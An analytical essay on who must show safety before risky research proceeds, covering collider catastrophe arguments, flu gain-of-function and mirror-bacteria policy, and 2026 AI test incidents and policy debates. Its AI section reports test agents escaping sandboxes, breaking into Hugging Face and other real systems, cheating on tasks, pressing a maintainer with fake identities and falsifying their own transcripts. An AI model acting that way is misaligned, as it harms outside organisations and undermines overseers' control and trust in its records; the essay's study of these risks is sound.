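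Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has a good figure for the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), they calculated how low that chance would have to be. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow a total risk of disaster of about 0.15 in a million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to stay below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume this without further argument. They wanted more analysis from people outside physics before the LHC started, though they expected it to start anyway.

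They set aside dangers that have no plausible mechanism, so their reasoning does not forbid everything, such as dropping a pencil. The usual reply to Manson's Catastrophe Principle is similar. They also accept that their own argument may be wrong, but if it has even a 10% chance of being right, the estimate in the example should rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The practical remedy is to find several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, both will fail only one time in a million. A 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC, by Mangano and a colleague, used this approach. Several theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would also have made charged black holes, and the Earth would have stopped them and already suffered the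 consequences. If the black holes could also lose their charge, any able to destroy the Earth quickly would have consumed very dense stars that astronomers can see are old. The three arguments share some physics, so they are not fully independent, but a single mistake is much less likely to defeat all of them.

### Flu viruses that spread more easily

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States then produced versions that spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The fear was that someone in a laboratory might become infected and start a pandemic, or that someone else might copy the work to start one deliberately. Scientists had no case of this virus escaping, but they knew that laboratory accidents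 happen and that flu can kill millions, so the danger was much less hypothetical than that of strangelets.

In December 2011 the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the main conclusions of the two studies, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). A month later, flu researchers from around the world announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 spread more easily in mammals. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, wrote that biomedical research in the United States had been suspended only once before, over recombinant DNA. As at Asilomar, the scientists were considering what the authorities might do. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reported that Fouchier acknowledged he and his colleagues worried the government might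 stop the research.

The pause in avian flu transmission studies lasted about a year. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and their co-signers declared it over because it had met its aims in some countries and nearly met them in others. They conceded that the research had risks, but argued that "the benefits of this work outweigh the risks" because a virus able to spread among mammals might also emerge in nature.

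A natural danger is a reason for research only as far as the research reduces it. Suppose a year of the work has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths. If a natural pandemic of the same size has a one in 100 chance each year, that is 100,000 expected deaths, and the research would have to prevent at least 1% of them to offset its own risk. It might well do that by guiding vaccines or surveillance, but the letter's argument from natural risk does not show that it would. The researchers had also judged for themselves when the conditions for resuming were met.

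The US government took over more of that judgment in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The NIH commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and in December 2017 the government ended the funding pause and adopted a system for reviewing proposals case by case. Funders could still approve a dangerous experiment if they judged the expected benefits large enough.

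In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The stricter replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was issued in July and prohibits such funding. It defines "dangerous gain-of-function" research as work that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven outcomes, and that could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible and helping it evade immunity. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson interprets the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

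The policy has a separate rule for borderline work. Before applying for funding, a researcher must state in writing whether the project could fall into the dangerous class. If it could, an independent board must review it, with a full risk assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of that class. If work already under way might turn dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher who makes a false statement can lose up to five years of federal funding. The policy also sets something like a threshold for concern, since experts must expect a bad outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

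Researchers doing borderline work must produce evidence for a board to judge, but the government has already decided that the possible benefits of work in the banned class do not justify the risks. Disputes over what belongs in that class are likely, because the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products and, under a footnote, officials should weigh the value of countermeasures. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are broad and that ending research in them would weaken the response to future outbreaks. One of its officers wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. An estimate of how many outbreaks such research has helped to stop would strengthen the objection, and the case for the ban would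 be stronger with an estimate of how often the research endangers people.

The ban also applies only to federally funded research. The policy encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks, and Jones Day (2026) noted in November that a working group had yet to explore rules for private research.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

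In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists asked their colleagues not to try to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. They explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the body clears them. A mirror bacterium might keep multiplying instead, in people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, so it could spread like an invasive species without predators.

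Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium infect anything, and all the evidence is about parts of this mechanism. Experiments show that cells have trouble cutting up mirror proteins, a step that normally helps the immune system respond, and that these proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Researchers have also grown common bacteria on nutrients that have no handedness, which suggests that mirror versions could feed on them too. Most of the 38 say they were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror life themselves. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Kate Adamala was one of them. People who give up their own research goal because of an argument have no obvious motive to exaggerate it, though they can still be mistaken.

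Adamala and colleagues argue that nobody should create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" emerges that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, which puts the burden of persuasion on anyone who wants to make them. They reject even weakened strains, which the scientists at Asilomar had relied on, because someone could later remove the weakness or copy the method. They also want to stop anyone from producing a full mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. But they propose no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

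Critics have questioned the biology more than the call for caution. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, reports that British scientific advisers considered the effects uncertain because reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients. Adamala and colleagues answer that achiral nutrients, which are identical to their mirror images, are common enough for growth, and that engineers could give the bacterium genes for using ordinary sugar. This shows that mirror bacteria could grow outside a laboratory, but not that they would compete successfully with the organisms already there.

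The standard of proof can also be criticized. If only an experiment with living mirror bacteria could supply compelling evidence, the rule would in effect be a permanent ban. Adamala and colleagues partly avoid this problem because the safety research they suggest, such as studies of how immune systems react to mirror molecules, doesn't require building a bacterium. However, they don't specify what result would be reassuring enough, and it would help if they did.

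The case against making mirror bacteria is strong even if the biology is doubtful, because the scientists making it expect little benefit from the bacteria. Chemists can already make many mirror molecules without them. If the bacteria would save 1,000 more lives than the alternatives but could kill a billion people, the expected deaths would outweigh the lives saved once the chance of disaster exceeded about one in a million. Few biologists could honestly say the risk is lower than that for an organism nobody has studied.

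Scientific and international bodies have mostly sided with the 38. According to Think Global Health, researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". KZ24 reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned in 2026 of possibly catastrophic consequences, and that specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss mirror life. RAND, an American research institute, published a strategy for preventing its creation. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, regulators cannot wait and adapt, because there would be few warning signs and it might already be too late to contain the first mirror organism once someone had made it.

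These are warnings and recommendations. At the end of July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out any policy response. But a footnote in the American policy of 20 July, the firmest decision so far, counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so the federal government will not fund it. Privately funded laboratories and laboratories in other countries could still try to create them.

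### Has nature already run the experiment?

| | Colliders | More transmissible flu | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared mechanism | Strangelets, black holes or vacuum decay | A laboratory infection or misuse starts a pandemic | Infection and spread that immune systems and predators cannot stop |
| Evidence beforehand | Theory, earlier searches, cosmic rays | Past pandemics and laboratory accidents | Experiments on mirror molecules |
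| Who had to show what | The laboratory's chosen reviewers, that disaster was implausible | At first the researchers, that they had explained benefits and safeguards; now applicants, that their work is outside the banned class | Anyone who wants to create them, that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous |
| Decision | Go ahead | Pause, resume, then an end to federal funding | Do not create them, with a US funding ban so far |

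The physicists could be confident about an experiment they had never done because something very similar had happened countless times in the sky. Flu researchers have only part of this advantage. Flu viruses mutate constantly, but those mutations do not show what would happen if a particular laboratory strain escaped. Mirror bacteria have no natural record. Evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so the lack of past mirror plagues is no evidence about what a mirror bacterium would do.

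The cases also differ in whether anyone can study safety without creating the hazard. Physicists could study it with telescopes. Flu researchers can count laboratory accidents and test barriers with harmless microbes, but the most direct way to test whether a certain change makes a dangerous virus spread is to make the virus. Safety is easier to study for mirror bacteria, because researchers can test many of the steps separately with molecules that cannot reproduce.

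Such tests could also rule out a disaster more quickly than they could confirm one. A disaster requires every step of the mechanism to work, so evidence that one necessary step reliably fails would be reassuring by itself. The Falmouth findings about *E. coli* K-12 were reassuring for much the same reason. One such finding would probably not be enough for mirror bacteria, since a strain that could not infect people might still spread through soil or kill plants.

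## What do the tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about frontier AI?

Until the summer of 2026, developers of frontier AI could plausibly say that their research carried a potential but undemonstrated risk, as Berg's group had said of recombinant DNA in 1974. Since then, developers have disclosed that models under test broke into the computers of real organisations. The break-ins did real but limited damage, so "no demonstrated harm" no longer describes the research. The catastrophe that critics fear most, in which AI systems escape human control or help someone kill a very large number of people, remains undemonstrated. Tests have also shown that models have potentially dangerous abilities, though these can exist for years without hurting anyone.

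### The Hugging Face breach

Developers test how well their models can attack computers so that they know which safeguards to add before release. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran such a test on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the open internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards that its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around the isolation, exchanged findings on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

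OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many were working on tasks that had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to cheat, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not help them.

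According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The breach was serious but repairable. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and OpenAI began rebuilding the cluster.

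METR's counts are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact their report. They relied on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Some of the agents' activity was also missing from the data.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The worst case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package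 registry removed it.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in July, a day after it started looking. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. For about three months, Anthropic could have truthfully said that it knew of no harm from its cybersecurity tests, although the harm had already occurred. A small spot check would probably have missed the incidents, because they involved only six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them.

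### The 122 British runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a similar problem on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on a hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities it had created to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm from any of the 19 actions.

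Nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from one model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even if all 122 runs had gone well, the rule of three means the true incident rate could still have been as high as about 2.5% per run, or about 250 incidents in 10,000 runs. A test of this size also has almost no power to detect rarer misbehaviour. If a model broke into real systems once in 23,500 runs, a test of 122 runs would show no break-ins 99.5% of the time.

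Even the 2.5% bound assumes independent runs, and these were not independent. One agent left accounts and materials online with instructions for reusing them, and later agents did so. The zero in the table's last row is even weaker evidence, because the five other models averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that behaved well in nine independent runs could still misbehave in up to 28% of runs.

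The ten bad runs don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use either. The exercise was hard, the filters were off, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. Those conditions don't fully explain the misbehavior, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had all they needed to solve the task properly. But AISI is right not to infer a general rate from its result.

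More cases may well turn up, as AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed its own cases on 4 August, the same day as AISI, and that the two had found attempts to compromise outside systems, some of which had succeeded.

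### Were these ordinary engineering failures?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Claude's machines had internet access even though Claude had been told in its prompt that they had none. A human expert told that everything was a simulation might also have attacked a realistic-looking company. The remedies are standard security practices: checking the connections beforehand, watching the test as it runs, and specifying which systems are off limits.

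Some outsiders see the Hugging Face breach in much the same way. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security consultancy IANS, points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a similar board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They closed some gaps, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

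These failures explain how the models reached outside systems, but not why they attacked them. One OpenAI agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then returned to the goal of solving its task. OpenAI lists misalignment among the causes, and found that its training had reinforced complex forms of cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. A newer Anthropic research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, although it had already broken in. Anthropic finds this encouraging, but admits that three isolated incidents cannot show that newer models behave better.

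The engineering explanation therefore fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, where agents had to break through the isolation before they could attack anyone. It is also only partly reassuring, because engineers will make mistakes again. The scientists at Asilomar wanted weakened bacteria because they, too, expected people to make mistakes. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that doesn't attack other people's computers even when its sandbox fails.

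But the two barriers, a model's restraint and its sandbox, may not fail independently. If each fails in one run out of 100, for unrelated reasons, both fail in one run out of 10,000. If restraint still fails in one run out of 100, but an agent without it can break the sandbox half the time, both fail in one run out of 200. OpenAI's case looks more like the second calculation, since the same agents ignored the limits of their task and broke out of the sandbox.

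### From a breach to a catastrophe

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote more cautiously that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". That is true at least of the risk that AI agents will break into other people's computers.

A catastrophe would require much more. AI systems would probably have to keep going while people tried to stop them, and do damage nobody could repair. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and a model that cheats on a difficult test may never try to take control of anything larger. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. OpenAI stopped training and running the model mainly responsible on 25 July, and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

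Still, critics no longer have to rely on conjecture for every step. Agents assigned to work alone organised themselves into large groups and got round technical controls. They also tampered with the records used to check on them. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. As with mirror bacteria, the evidence covers only parts of the feared mechanism, but here researchers have seen those parts work in real systems.

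How much the breaches should raise an estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how much more likely they are if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and thinks such breaches are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe should raise the estimate to about 9.5%. If they instead think capable agents in badly guarded tests would cause breaches in either world, they should hardly change it. Nobody has measured how much more likely the breaches are, so it is not surprising that OpenAI saw a warning in its incident while Anthropic drew "cautious optimism" from its own.

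The small amount of damage is not strong evidence that the next incident will be small. AISI writes that in several of its cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had been less careful, people could have installed the malicious code.

All these incidents also happened during safety tests, which the law often exempts from product rules. But an agent with internet access can cause harm far outside the laboratory during a test, just as an organism can spread during its first trial.

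### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

Another fear is that AI could teach untrained people to make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

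In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control group. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, so this result does not prove that AI doesn't help. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 of every 1,000 novices could finish the core tasks without AI, the interval allows for about 16 to 173 finishing with it.

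The trial had so little power because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the control group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone initially thought it equally likely that AI doubles the odds or does nothing. With a 5% false-positive rate, a result of "no significant difference" should lower their belief in a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. If they had instead started with a 50% belief in a tripling, the same result should lower that belief to about 22%.

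Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so its result is better treated as a suggestion than as a finding. Other results also favored the AI group. More people in that group than in the control group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group.

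This does not demonstrate danger, because the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one continuous project. It does not demonstrate safety either, because the data are compatible with a substantial benefit from AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial was still useful because it showed that very large effects were unlikely, at least for novices with the models of mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. A fivefold benefit is well outside both intervals. After the forecasters saw the result and one another's estimates, their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together. In a post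 for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

### Why AI tests can miss a danger

Tests on a computer gave very different results from the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. The two studies can both be right, because answering a question about cells is easier than keeping cells alive. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube, rather than any AI model, as their most helpful resource.

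Question sets have also become too easy. According to the METR post, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. When models scored below experts, their scores were useful evidence that they could not teach a novice much. Once most models score near the top, the test cannot show that any of them is safe, because a harmless model and a dangerous one may get the same score. It also cannot measure further progress, so a new model could be much more capable than the last and score almost the same.

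A test can also underestimate a model if its users get poor results from it, which researchers call weak elicitation. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices working with the same models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, although images might have helped it spot mistakes. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI. A determined attacker could practise for months or use better tools, so a failure by these novices is weak evidence about what such an attacker could do. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would elsewhere.

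Developers replace models faster than researchers can study them. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and developers launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, but the models they had tested were from the previous summer. Suppose a trial has a 73% chance of detecting a dangerous effect in the model it tests, and an effect present in today's model has a 50% chance of having been present in that older one. The trial would then have had about a 37% chance of detecting today's danger.

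The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each new model. The trial cost $1.9 million, but the post identifies a shortage of skilled staff, rather than money, as the main obstacle to running more. The proposal assumes that a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a danger. It would not work if nobody could reverse the model's release, or if the harm could become intolerable before the next trial. It could also fail if developers relied on an old result for too long. AISI made that mistake with internet access, which it had judged an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

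## Should AI developers have to show safety before they proceed?

Critics of frontier AI can now give a concrete reason for concern, because AI agents have already carried out parts of the mechanism the critics fear. Developers therefore owe them an answer, and the dispute is about what should happen while that answer is incomplete. Some people want development to stop until someone shows that the next step is safe, while others want it to continue unless someone shows that it is dangerous. A third group, including the heads of some of the companies, wants development to go more slowly.

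### Safety first

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, they include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists in the world.

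The signers put the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to build superintelligence, and the standard is high because convincing one regulator would not be enough. Their other condition is consent. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers object that companies are pursuing the technology without broad public consent. Even if a company's engineers could show that superintelligence had only a 1% chance of killing everyone, that would mean 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, and the people at risk could reasonably want a say in whether to accept that risk.

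The Statement does not restrict existing AI products, which makes it easier to support than a halt to all AI research. Its weak point is that the ban can't end until experts agree. If they disagree because they see the world differently, more evidence may never resolve the disagreement, and the ban would be permanent in practice. A signer could answer that experts need to agree only about a particular system and the methods for controlling it, which is easier than agreeing about the future of AI.

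Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that developers must show that people could control a superintelligent system before they build one, and that nobody has shown this. He has a point, because a developer who promises to control something more capable than its controllers is making a claim without precedent, and that claim needs support. But Yampolskiy also thinks that full control is probably impossible. If he requires full control, he is setting a standard of certainty that no developer could meet, and it would be clearer to call for a permanent ban.

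Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life therefore obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about its size. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute how far the principle extends, and Judge Weeramantry took a similar view of nuclear tests in a dissent. A duty to regulate also requires less than making developers prove safety, because a state might fulfil it by ordering tests. Their weakest premise is that experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero". Almost every activity carries some risk, so the argument would be stronger if it began from a mechanism that the evidence supports.

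Two American politicians, Sanders and Casar, have turned the demand into a bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to their summary, it would ban anyone from developing an AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on less advanced systems would pause until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison.

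Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which he plans to reintroduce in January 2027, combines a pause with a ban. The pause would end once developers had a procedure for making their case for safety. The ban has no such procedure, so even a developer with excellent evidence of safety could not use that evidence to proceed. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* adds that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities had become unacceptable.

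### Innovation without permission

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise, and that governments that plan around the worst case also prevent useful inventions, a loss that nobody notices. His argument works well for a product whose faults appear early and whose maker can fix them. For AI, as for an organism that can spread, the argument depends on people being able to recover from the first serious harm.

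Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor thus reject the premise that Druzin and colleagues treat as common ground.

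The asteroid comparison only partly fits, because astronomers could watch the asteroid without bringing it any closer. AI researchers can learn a good deal from existing models, but someone may have to build a much more capable model to find out how it behaves.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This undermines arguments for restriction that start from a figure such as 10%, but it equally undermines claims that the benefits outweigh the risk, so the decision has to rest on something else.

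Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is politically illegitimate for a liberal democracy to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to licensing everyone who trains a model. But a bystander can use the same principle against the developer, whose belief that the work is safe is also controversial, and who asks others to bear the consequences if that belief is wrong.

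They have a further reason to expect that dangerous systems would fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence both for and against this. OpenAI did stop the model mainly responsible, but nobody had trusted the agents with Hugging Face's servers. They got access during a test, so requiring systems to earn trust before deployment would not have stopped them.

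Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead of restrictions, by which they mean preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They developed the idea in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. A terrorist with a capable model would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the plan came from an AI. Restricting the models would require controlling research and publication, and would gain little time, because freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

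This argument is strong when defences keep working long after a restriction has stopped delaying harm. Suppose a new AI ability would enable crime that does 100 million euros of damage a month, and a restriction delays its spread by four months. The restriction prevents 400 million euros of damage in total. Defences that halve the damage prevent 50 million every month, so after eight months they have prevented as much as the restriction, and they continue to help. Using the four months to build the defences would be better still, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release can give defenders time to prepare. They want a stronger justification for precaution when the harm has not yet occurred and milder remedies exist, but they do not rule it out.

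Resilience is therefore a good answer to many forms of misuse, but a much weaker one to the possibility that AI systems permanently escape human control, since society could not recover afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor can set that possibility aside only because they think it is so doubtful.

### Waiting for evidence

Nearly everyone in this debate wants policy to follow the evidence, but they disagree about what to do before there is enough of it. The first International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Governments that act on limited evidence risk a false positive, in which their measures turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they risk a false negative, in which society is unprepared or it is too late to act, especially if the abilities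 of AI models jump suddenly. The experts mention two ways to ease the dilemma: measures that take effect when new evidence of risk appears, and a requirement that developers provide evidence of safety before release.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that demanding a high standard of evidence can be a tactic for delay. Tobacco companies held off regulation for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled. Casper and his colleagues also point out that the available evidence is a biased sample, because AI companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to document harms that have already happened than harms without precedent. They conclude that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, for instance by making developers document their systems and report what they find.

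Under the American chemicals law of 1976, the regulator sometimes needed evidence that a chemical was dangerous before it could order safety tests. A government that refuses to require tests of AI models until someone proves harm would repeat that mistake.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, offered a partial reply in *Science* in July 2025. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, they still call for evidence but argue that policy should also help produce it faster. They recommend encouraging tests before release, more openness about companies' safety practices, monitoring for harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who examine the models.

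This is close to what Casper and his colleagues want, so there is surprisingly little disagreement about the burden of production. Even opponents of restriction would have developers disclose and test more. The remaining dispute is about the burden of persuasion, specifically whether a company may proceed if it tests honestly and the results are inconclusive. Bommasani and his co-authors can recommend better evidence without answering that question, but a regulator will have to answer it.

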